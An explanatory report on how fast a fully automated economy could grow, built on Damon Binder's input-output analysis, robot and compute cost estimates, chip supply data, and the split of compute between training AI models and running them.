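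The latest detailed US input-output tables cover 2017, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes years to turn the answers into tables. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Damon Binder, uses these tables. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works mainly on pandemic preparedness. The first part assumes full automation with 2017 production methods. The figures below include Binder's May 2026 revision, which changed the costs of robots and compute to make them more realistic and lowered the growth rates somewhat.

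### From purchases to a growth rate

Suppose a single industry makes everything. It sells $100 of goods a year, uses up $50 of them as materials, and owns $60 of buildings and equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. It also pays $30 in wages. If its workers cost nothing and its owners reinvested everything, it would have $44 a year left for new capital (100 − 50 − 6), so it could grow by 44/60, or 73 percent, a year.

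The calculation counts robots and compute as extra capital. In Binder's central estimate, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 5 cents' worth of data centers, plus 10 cents' worth of robots if the work is physical. Replacing the $30 of wages then takes $4.50 of capital, and growth falls only to 68 percent. If robots and compute cost ten times as much, replacing the workers takes $45 of capital, and growth falls to 38 percent.

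The real calculation covers 398 industries. Binder takes each industry's purchases from the input-output table, and its capital and depreciation from official estimates for about 60 types of asset, from trucks to warehouses. Businesses also depend on publicly owned roads, water systems and power companies, and including these raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The eigenvalue method from the section on von Neumann then gives the fastest-growing mix of industries and its growth rate.

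In that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, up from 1 percent today, and construction makes up 20 percent, up from 5 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centers 0.5 percent.

### What a robot costs

Robots take up so little of output because Binder assumes a humanoid body will cost $30,000. Estimates of the current cost range from about that figure to a few hundred thousand dollars, partly because companies still make humanoids in small numbers. A humanoid's parts resemble a car's. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

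A robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder considers it pessimistic to assume humanoid robots, because a self-driving truck is cheaper than an ordinary truck plus a robot to drive it.

Current robots lack the dexterity and intelligence for most jobs, and the calculation assumes that better AI will fix this. Binder argues that the missing part has been control rather than hardware, because people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and now use them to perform surgery. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work under human control, but they don't establish how soon AI will control them equally well.

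The economy takes much longer than six weeks to double because robots need steel, machine tools and buildings, which the economy also has to reproduce. The doubling time depends on how many hours the machines run. The table gives growth in percent a year, compounded continuously, so a rate of 79 percent multiplies output by 2.2 in a year.

| How factories operate | Free labor | Central robot and compute costs | Tenfold costs | Doubling time at central costs (months) |
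|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 61 | 56 | 33 | 15 |
| At full capacity within today's shifts | 77 | 72 | 42 | 11.6 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime ("emergency") | 85 | 79 | 46 | 10.6 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 138 | 126 | 69 | 6.6 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows and uses emergency operation, which gives 78.8 percent growth, as the main case. These growth rates assume that machines wear out equally fast however hard they are run. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower under emergency operation and 9 points lower with no downtime.

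In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth from 79 to 46 percent and raises the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but the drop contradicts his essay's claim that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

Results are similar for other industrial countries. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 OECD countries at current operating hours, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, growth ranges from 39 percent in Germany to 68 percent in France, with the US at 54 percent.

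### Delays and consumption

The 79 percent figure assumes that new capital starts producing immediately and that nobody consumes anything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes these assumptions step by step. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Emergency operation (percent a year) | No downtime (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 85 | 138 |
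| Cost of robots and compute | 79 | 126 |
| Twice as much capital in mining and fossil fuels | 70 | 120 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 59 | 95 |
| Consumption | 32 | 57 |

The delays used in the lag equation given earlier are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A building's materials arrive gradually, so on average they wait about half of the construction time. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a building that takes a year to finish. Most factories now take one to two years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory faster, in 168 days according to Binder or ten months according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges of rapid AI progress.

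Longer delays reduce growth more. If new buildings came into use only after two years and new equipment after half a year, growth would fall from 79 to 46 percent, even without extra mining costs.

Consumption makes an even larger difference. The last row uses one illustrative set of saving preferences and implies a doubling time of 2.2 years under emergency operation. Binder gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, but this corresponds to growth at roughly half of the 79 percent, without the deductions for mining and delays. If people reinvested only 20 percent of what remained after replacing worn-out capital, growth would be about 16 percent and doubling would take more than four years.

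Binder expects competition to make people reinvest much more than that. If two equally large countries could each grow by 80 percent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output of the second after two years. Rival governments and companies therefore have a strong reason to invest. The argument is weaker for households, which may prefer to spend what their machines earn.

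### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy can't switch to the fastest-growing mix immediately because it makes too little of the machinery that mix requires. The second part of the series calculates the fastest route to that mix, starting from actual US output. It uses a table of 71 industries and requires that consumption never fall below today's level.

Machinery and metals double within months, because current production is small compared with what fast growth requires. Of the industries that matter for growth, power and other utilities are the slowest to double. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare output to redirect, and power plants need a lot of capital. Since every industry needs energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

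With no delays and as much investment as the economy can use, utilities double in 2.4 years under emergency operation and in 4.3 years at today's operating hours. The table shows how delays and lower investment change the 2.4-year figure.

| Maximum share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | First doubling (years from start) | Second doubling (years from start) |
|---|---|---|---|
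| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | over 10 |

Binder's summary estimate, that energy output would double in about four years, is close to the second row. The second doubling comes faster because by then the economy has mostly shifted to the new mix. Investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, since most of them produce things people need or, like houses, are of little use to factories.

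Under emergency operation, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This boom might not feel like abundance to ordinary people at first. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would get more expensive and factories might hire more people for a while.

The four years begin when AI can already do all the work and investors know exactly where to put their money. Binder acknowledges that a real transition could start more slowly, while builders are still learning automated construction. On the other hand, the economy may already have shifted toward robots and machinery by the time full automation is possible.

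### Why 1947 methods reproduce faster

Current production methods suit an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. The third part of the series is about how fast a robot economy could grow with methods that suit it better but need no new technology.

Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human staff, such as offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments. Removing these raises growth from 68 to 88 percent a year when delays are estimated industry by industry. AI managers could also bring average factories closer to the best ones, which make about 50 percent more from the same inputs. Binder assumes that about a third of this gap would close.

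Equipment could also become cheaper and less durable, like the one-year solar power system in the previous section. Because robots and compute would cost only about 8 percent of a human wage, factories could use more robots and less specialized machinery. All four changes together raise growth to between 128 and 141 percent, so the economy doubles in about six months.

One check on this idea is to apply the free-labor calculation to older US tables. Binder did this and found that the maximum growth rate had fallen by more than half since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also capital per unit of output. That helps when workers are scarce, but a robot economy can build more workers, so it grows faster when it needs less capital for the same output.

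In the one-industry example, an older production method allows faster growth than the modern one only if robots and compute are cheap. Suppose that to make $100 of goods, the older method needs $40 of equipment and $45 of labor, while the modern one needs $60 of equipment and $30 of labor. With robots and compute at their central cost, the older method allows growth of 97 percent and the modern one 68 percent. At ten times that cost, the older method allows 37 percent and the modern one 38 percent.

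A robot economy can't rely entirely on 1947 production methods, because nobody then knew how to make robots or modern chips. Binder therefore imagines the US of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each with its own production methods. The 2017 island supplies robots and compute to the others. The islands also trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminum and electricity, and each makes everything else itself. In 97 industries, the goods are similar enough to compare with those in at least some of the older tables.

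If the islands trade only goods that the tables measure in physical units, such as tonnes, and have no facilities for human staff, growth reaches 112 percent a year. If they trade all comparable goods, and also have better management and less durable equipment, it reaches 169 to 184 percent. Binder's overall estimate is growth of 100 to 200 percent a year, which would double the economy every four to eight months.

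The upper part of that range is much less certain than the 79 percent. For many goods the comparison relies on inflation-adjusted prices, which may miss changes in quality. Estimates of how easily labor can replace machines are based on small changes in wages, but here the price of labor falls by more than 90 percent. Binder warns against taking the resulting numbers too seriously.

### How quickly each industry could replace itself

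The fourth part of the series extends energy payback time to other industries. For steelmakers, for example, the payback time is how long they take to produce the steel needed to replace their plants. The times below assume today's energy sources and leave out facilities for human staff.

| Industry | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 |
| Electric power | 30 |
| Machine tools | 29 |
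| Iron and steel | 18 |
| Compute | 10 |

Since oil and gas extraction pays back in 41 days, it can't grow by more than about 900 percent a year. The whole economy can grow by only the 115 percent given earlier, because each payback time counts just one of the many products an industry needs. In the two-good economy of the section on von Neumann, robots would pay back in half a year and equipment in one year, so equipment limits growth to 100 percent. But the economy grows by only 67 percent because it has to reproduce both. A short payback time for an industry or a humanoid robot therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth.

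Better technology could shorten these times. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes designs for the solar power system described in the previous section and for the factories that would build it. One is an aluminum smelting cell, built to last a single year, that handles as much energy in 16 days as went into building it, compared with 38 days for today's aluminum industry. The improvement comes mostly from lighter plants, since the best iron and aluminum producers already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum of energy.

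### Other estimates from physical production

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from May 2025, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because individual workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be three times better organized, and twice as many people would do manual work. In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom. Forethought's later interview, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, uses the same stages but calls the third "atomically precise manufacturing."

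The tenfold figure is the weakest of these estimates because it assumes AI could completely close the gap between average and top firms, which is about threefold. Binder assumes that only a third of the gap between factories would close.

*The Industrial Explosion* gives two estimates for the robot stage. The first starts from US manufacturing, which adds about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of capital, so it needs about two years to produce as much as its capital is worth. Better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be expensive, which raises the doubling time to one to two years, but cheap AI engineers bring it back down to about a year.

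*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses a $100,000 robot as an example. The robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year but works five times the hours, so it does $250,000 of work a year. It costs about $25,000 a year to run. The paper puts the return at 200 percent a year and the payback at less than six months. Another example in the paper assumes that automated factories can double in number every two years. If three-quarters of them build more factories and the rest make other things, doubling takes two and a half years.

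| Estimate | Doubling time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, 2017 methods | 10.6 months | Delays, consumption |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adapted methods | 4 to 8 months | Consumption |
| *The Industrial Explosion*, value of factory output | About 1 year | Differences between industries |
| *The Industrial Explosion*, cost of a robot | About 1 year | Most of the supply chain |
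| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cost of a robot | Under 6 months | Factories and other equipment |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, factories | 2.5 years | Any calculation of the two-year figure |

These estimates are not fully independent, since *The Industrial Explosion* credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did earlier work for Binder's project, with suggesting the factory method. The robot calculations also assume that a robot will keep earning a human wage, which can't last if the number of robots doubles every few months. So they are better evidence that investors would rush to build robots than of how fast the whole economy could grow.

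Forethought also expects growth to speed up. If robots became half as expensive to build, their number would grow twice as fast, and data on other products suggest that the cost would halve after one to five doublings of the number of robots. The shortest doubling times in both works come from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes. These examples show that complex self-replicating things can multiply quickly, but they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could grow, because a fruit fly feeds on ready-made organic matter and doesn't have to produce power lines or steel beams.

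One reader of Binder's series suggested making the machines smaller, since many industrial processes speed up as equipment shrinks. The reader had separately estimated that a machine shop with human workers could copy itself in about a year. With machines a fifth of the normal size, longer hours and less durable equipment, the estimate fell to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, so some industries could still slow the others down.

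### A ceiling, not a forecast

A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder thought the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the method gives an upper limit on growth and assumes that machines can do all the work.

Binder replies to skeptical economists that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. His figures largely support this, since even the economy that reinvests only 20 percent grows by about 16 percent a year, several times as fast as today's rich countries. The argument would be weaker if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much compute. Binder accepts that this could slow growth a lot, but he expects compute costs to fall too quickly for the slowdown to last.

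Partial automation is a harder case. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. This would take less than four years at 79 percent growth and a little over nine at 32 percent. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. The argument works for tasks that most people can learn, but a task that needs rare skills would become a bottleneck much sooner.

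Averaging is another source of error. Official capital statistics cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 detailed industries the same capital per dollar of output as the broad industry it belongs to. This could hide a slow but essential process. But averaging doesn't always make growth look faster. For the US, the table with 45 industries gives a rate of 54 percent, lower than the 61 percent from the table with 398.

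### Could chip factories hold everything back?

Another reader thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely but suspected that cutting-edge chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year could be difficult with current technology. djbinder answered that chipmaking needs too small a share of the economy's capital to slow growth much, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. He added that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But he hadn't studied the question in detail and conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

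The reader wasn't convinced that money alone could rapidly expand such a complex industry, and thought the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another comment was that it may be hard to build many more of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but that older types of chip would be much easier to mass-produce.

The capital statistics could hide a bottleneck because Binder uses averages for broad industries, which treat a chip factory as no more capital-intensive than the average electronics maker. But higher costs alone probably wouldn't stop growth. In the lag equation, if the economy grows by 60 percent a year, a three-year wait for new chips has the same effect as making them about six times as expensive. The tenfold-cost case assumes a larger penalty for data centers and still allows 46 percent growth.

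That supports Binder's answer for an economy that has settled into steady growth. The early years are harder to assess because the tables record what chipmakers bought in 2017, but not how quickly their suppliers could learn to build more of the most specialized machines. Binder's model of the transition groups chips with other electronics, so it can't show whether chips would run short while electronics as a whole kept growing.

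## Measurements of compute: how many AI workers it supports and at what cost

A shortage of chips would matter more if each AI worker needed a lot of compute. Binder's central estimate assumes that it needs very little, only 5 cents' worth of data centers for each dollar of yearly wages. Three quantities determine how many workers a given stock of chips can support:

AI workers = compute stock × software efficiency / compute needed per worker.

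The compute stock is the number of operations that all available chips can do per second. Software efficiency starts at 1 and rises to 2 when better software does the same work with half the operations. If the stock triples in a year while efficiency doubles, the number of AI workers rises sixfold.

Economists know how much AI compute exists much more precisely than how much an AI worker needs. Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, with a margin of error of less than 20 percent, but plausible estimates of the compute needed to match one human brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

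### How much compute matches a human brain?

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to do tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software.

Carlsmith relied mostly on estimates of how much computation it would take to reproduce the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. These made anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second seem plausible. Another method starts from a part of the nervous system that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain. A third method uses the brain's energy budget to limit how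 much computing it can do, since physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Partly because of this limit, Carlsmith saw less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second.

All of these figures estimate how much compute would be enough, and the minimum could be far lower. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of a brain's compute but multiplies faster than any person, and AI may find similar shortcuts in other work. But Carlsmith warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have been inclined toward low estimates.

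Besides being fast enough, a computer has to store what the brain stores and move that data quickly. One researcher who simulated a brain didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

### What one server could replace

Binder used Carlsmith's central figure to work out what an AI worker costs. A server with eight H100s does about 30 × 10^15 operations per second and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes 0.23 × 10^15 operations per second on average. The server therefore replaces about 130 people if it has work around the clock.

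At $60,000 each, those people would earn $7.8 million a year, so the server pays for itself in about three weeks. Binder's series gives "about a week," but that would require wages of $170,000. Binder's figure for the server's speed also looks too high, probably because it includes a feature that lets the chip skip zeros, which only some programs can use. Price data from Epoch AI imply about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100, or 16 × 10^15 for eight. At that speed, the server replaces 70 people and pays for itself in a little over five weeks.

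Both corrections matter little compared with the uncertainty about the brain. The table keeps Binder's speed and adds the cost of renting the chips at Binder's rate of $2.50 per chip per hour.

| Operations per second to match a brain | People replaced by one server | Time to repay the server | Rent per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 13,000 | 5 hours | less than 1 cent |
| 10^15 | 130 | 3 weeks | 67 cents |
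| 10^17 | 1.3 | 5.4 years | $67 |

In the last row, AI workers need 100 times as much compute as in Binder's central case. At that level, a firm paying people $30 an hour would keep its human workers even if AI could do the job equally well. So Carlsmith's plausible range includes both an economy where mental work is nearly free and one where automating it isn't worthwhile at current chip prices.

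Binder's pessimistic case raised costs only tenfold. In the one-industry example from the previous section, if AI needed 100 times as much compute, growth would fall from 68 to 13 percent a year, because most of the capital would then be data centers. That is still fast by historical standards, but no longer a doubling every year.

### Measuring what today's agents use

Researchers can avoid the brain comparison by measuring how much hardware current AI models use when running. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 to 2027. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

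One estimate of the number of AI workers starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component whose supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. It uses these shipments to calculate the number of chips, then multiplies that by the number of agents one chip can run at the same time. Each agent counts as 4.2 full-time employees because it works 168 hours a week instead of 40.

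| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time employees with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | about 33 to 170 million | 140 to 700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the lowest figure exceeds the total hours they work. Delays in building data centers could postpone putting some of these chips into use.

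Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. A fifth of the top-tier agents is 7 to 33 million, so an hour of one agent's time would sell for roughly $9 to $90, depending on which revenue estimate goes with which number of agents. Even $9 is 13 times the 67 cents in the brain-based calculation.

Part of this gap is profit and the cost of developing the models, so it doesn't prove that current AI needs 13 times as much compute as a brain. An hour of an agent's time can also contain far more than an hour of human work, because agents often work faster. What an employer really wants to know is the cost of a finished task:

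cost per finished task = (compute per attempt + checking per attempt) / share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose a firm has a task that takes a person one hour and costs $30. An agent uses $4 of compute per attempt, a person spends $5 worth of time checking each result, and half of the attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $18, so the agent is worth using. If only a quarter of the attempts succeeded, it would cost $36 and the firm would keep the person. Making compute ten times cheaper would lower that to $21.60, of which $20 would be the cost of checking.

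AI agents can still succeed in only a small share of attempts at real jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in a November 2026 test, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Li and Bye's figure of hundreds of millions therefore measures working hours, and those agents could replace fewer people than that for now.

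### How many chips there are

By January 2026, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Together the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, which is roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

These chips each perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, for a total of about 3 × 10^22, which is 30 times the figure Restrepo used for all the world's computers. If a brain's work requires 10^15 operations per second, eight billion people have about 270 times as much computing power as AI chips, compared with the 8,000 times implied by Restrepo's numbers.

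The same stock would support 30 million brains running at once. Trammell and Korinek get a lower figure, about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, partly because they count only Nvidia's chips, which make up a little over 60 percent of the total. The rest of the difference probably comes from how precisely the chips store numbers. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers but half as many on 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's chips alone would support about 9 million brains, which is close to Trammell and Korinek's estimate.

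The world also has about ten million human researchers. Ten million virtual researchers would work around the clock, so they would work as many hours as over 40 million people. This assumes that the software exists and that nobody needs the chips for anything else.

Compute is growing much faster than any human workforce. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales are a better guide to future growth, and Epoch AI finds that the compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's chips are growing faster. In the third quarter of 2026, its supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data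 Insights*. Those shipments equal about an eighth of the world's stock in January.

Operations per second can understate this growth. To write each word, a model has to fetch billions of numbers from memory and pass results between chips, and the processors are often idle until this data arrives. Li (2026) therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and communication, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales data and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, so each operation is more useful for running agents.

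### Cheaper chips, more chips

The stock can grow because each dollar buys more compute or because companies spend more dollars. Epoch AI's quarterly data make it possible to separate the two:

| | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the quarter (2025 dollars) | $15.5 billion | $60.1 billion | 3.9× |
| Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 0.89 | 2.32 | 2.6× |
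| Compute sold (millions of H100 equivalents) | 0.53 | 5.4 | 10× |

Higher spending contributed more to the growth of the compute stock than cheaper chips did, but spending can't keep growing at that rate for long. It roughly doubled each year, and another seven years of doubling would bring it to about $30 trillion a year, more than the output of the United States in 2024. After that, spending on chips could grow only as fast as the economy. In the growth models of earlier sections, spending could still grow quickly because AI workers make the economy grow faster. But the recent growth of the compute stock comes mostly from investors who expect those workers to be valuable, so we can't use that growth to estimate how fast an economy of AI workers would expand its own stock.

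Cheaper chips are a steadier source of growth. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. That is slightly faster than the two years Hanson assumed for computers. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years is a short period for such an uneven trend, but the rate is also 49 percent a year between Nvidia's P100 from 2016 and its GB300 from 2025, which is about 37 times as cost-effective.

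These figures use the peak speeds that manufacturers state, so real programs may gain more or less. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore make compute cheaper by reducing margins, even if chips don't improve.

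### Better software

Software progress is harder to measure, because nobody sells a unit of software efficiency. Researchers can instead track the price of reaching a fixed score on a test. Estimates vary widely:

| Source | What falls | How much it falls each year |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, cited by Trammell and Korinek | Compute needed for a given ability | to about half |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Price of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
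| Epoch AI (2026) | Price of benchmark performance | about 13-fold |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Price of matching earlier models | 9- to 900-fold |

The second row comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which compiles the largest dataset so far of what it costs to run benchmarks. The third comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026). In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The fastest falls in the last row were also the most recent when Epoch AI measured them, so they may not last.

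Prices fall partly because chips improve. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year and chips' performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold, software and everything else account for a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7. Li's index suggests that chips have improved at running models by about 1.8 times more than their operations per second indicate. Dividing by that too leaves a factor of 1.9 to 3.8, much closer to Eth and Davidson's estimate that the compute needed halves each year. This calculation is rough, and lower profit margins could explain some of the remaining decline.

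All these estimates describe the price of an ability that AI already has. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. An employer who needs the best model available may therefore see little or no fall in price, even though last year's ability is now very cheap.

Software also determines how much ability a company gets from the compute it uses for training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have been the main cause of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

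Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, report that most of the improvement in language models from 2014 to 2023 came from buying more hardware. Better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, or about threefold a year, and more efficient hardware added a factor of 45. Kaplan's statement covers a later period, when one company's spending on individual training runs mattered less. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. The software term in the identity may therefore depend on the compute term, and a slowdown in chip supply could slow both.

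### The case for slower growth

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep getting cheaper quickly. They show that performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors rose by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008 and only 8 percent from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer because they do many calculations in parallel. But chip components are approaching the size of atoms, and Thompson and colleagues expect the same physical limits to apply to AI chips.

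So far the slowdown hasn't reached AI chips. Thompson and colleagues' own factor of 45 for hardware between 2014 and 2023 works out to 53 percent a year, about the same as Epoch AI's 49 percent since 2023. Physical limits could still end this trend. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did, after inflation, which is a warning sign because part of the newer chip's speed comes from its being a larger and more expensive product.

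Their other argument is that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. If those costs fell slowly, companies might stop adding compute long before AI took over most work. How long a cost gap lasts depends on what improves:

| What improves | Yearly gain | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips | 1.5× | 11.5 |
| Chips, while the compute needed halves each year | 3× | 4.2 |
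| Price of benchmark performance, Gundlach and colleagues | 5× to 10× | 2 to 3 |
| Price of benchmark performance, Epoch AI | 13× | 1.8 |

Even an AI worker that needs 100 times as much compute as Carlsmith's central estimate would therefore become affordable within a few years if software keeps improving, and within about a decade if it doesn't. The uncertainty about the brain, which looked overwhelming in the server example, affects only when AI workers become affordable. The computer-vision study that Thompson and colleagues cite forecasts that humans would keep doing the work for decades even if costs halve every year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap closes in under seven years, so the forecast must involve much larger gaps. Such gaps are plausible for a small firm that would need its own system for a minor task. The result may not apply to a general AI model, which spreads the cost of development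 over millions of users.

Thompson and colleagues use ARC-AGI-2, the test of unfamiliar rules mentioned earlier, to illustrate the problem. The best AI score in 2025 was 16 percent, far below the average person's 62 percent, even though spending per task had risen more than a thousandfold. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the test's organizers (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). AI can therefore go from a low score on a test to a high one within about a year, so a low score is weak evidence that AI will continue to lack a skill. The 95.8 percent score alone doesn't show how much compute the model used.

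### What users will actually pay

The cost of making compute sets its price only if supply can keep up with demand. Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do. Companies willing to pay more would then bid up the price of the best models, and ordinary users would switch to smaller ones. An AI worker would become more expensive even as chips got cheaper to produce. Human wages would benefit for a while, because in Restrepo's model a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the compute that could replace them.

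Li and Bye consider the opposite possibility, that companies build more capacity than customers want. The revenue of leading AI developers has recently grown fivefold a year and would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 at that rate. That is well below the $2.6 trillion the new chips could earn at current prices, even if only a fifth of them served customers. Either demand has to grow faster than it has, or prices have to fall. Cheaper agents would replace people in more jobs, but the chips would earn less, and investors might order fewer.

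## Dividing compute between training AI models and running them: theory and simulation

Training makes each AI worker better, and using more compute to run models increases the number of workers. A chip can't do both at the same time, so a company or economy with limited compute has to divide it between the two.

### Better workers or more workers

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of compute, C, and spends a share s of it on training. The quality of an AI worker, meaning how much useful work it does in an hour, rises as training compute to the power a. Better-trained models are usually larger, so the compute needed to run one worker also rises, as training compute to the power b. The number of workers equals running compute divided by the cost of running one, which gives

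effective labor = (s × C)^a × (1 − s) × C / (s × C)^b

= C^(1 + a − b) × s^(a − b) × (1 − s).

At the best value of s, a little more training adds exactly as much as it takes away from running. This happens when (a − b) / s = 1 / (1 − s), so

best training share = (a − b) / (1 + a − b).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the best share of compute for training is one third. Four times as much training makes each worker four times as productive but doubles the compute needed to run it, so each unit of running compute produces twice as much work. If a were no larger than b, the compute needed to run each worker would rise at least as fast as its productivity, and extra training would be pointless.

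The company can miss the best share somewhat and still get close to the maximum. With these exponents, it gets 93 percent of the maximum if it uses 20 percent of its compute for training, and 92 percent if it uses half. It does badly only at the extremes, getting 25 percent of the maximum if it uses 90 percent for training.

Doubling total compute multiplies effective labor by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The company has twice as much compute for running the model, and each unit of it does about 1.4 times as much work because the model was trained with twice as much compute. In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that a company can't get this gain from human workers because it can't train one person and then copy the result.

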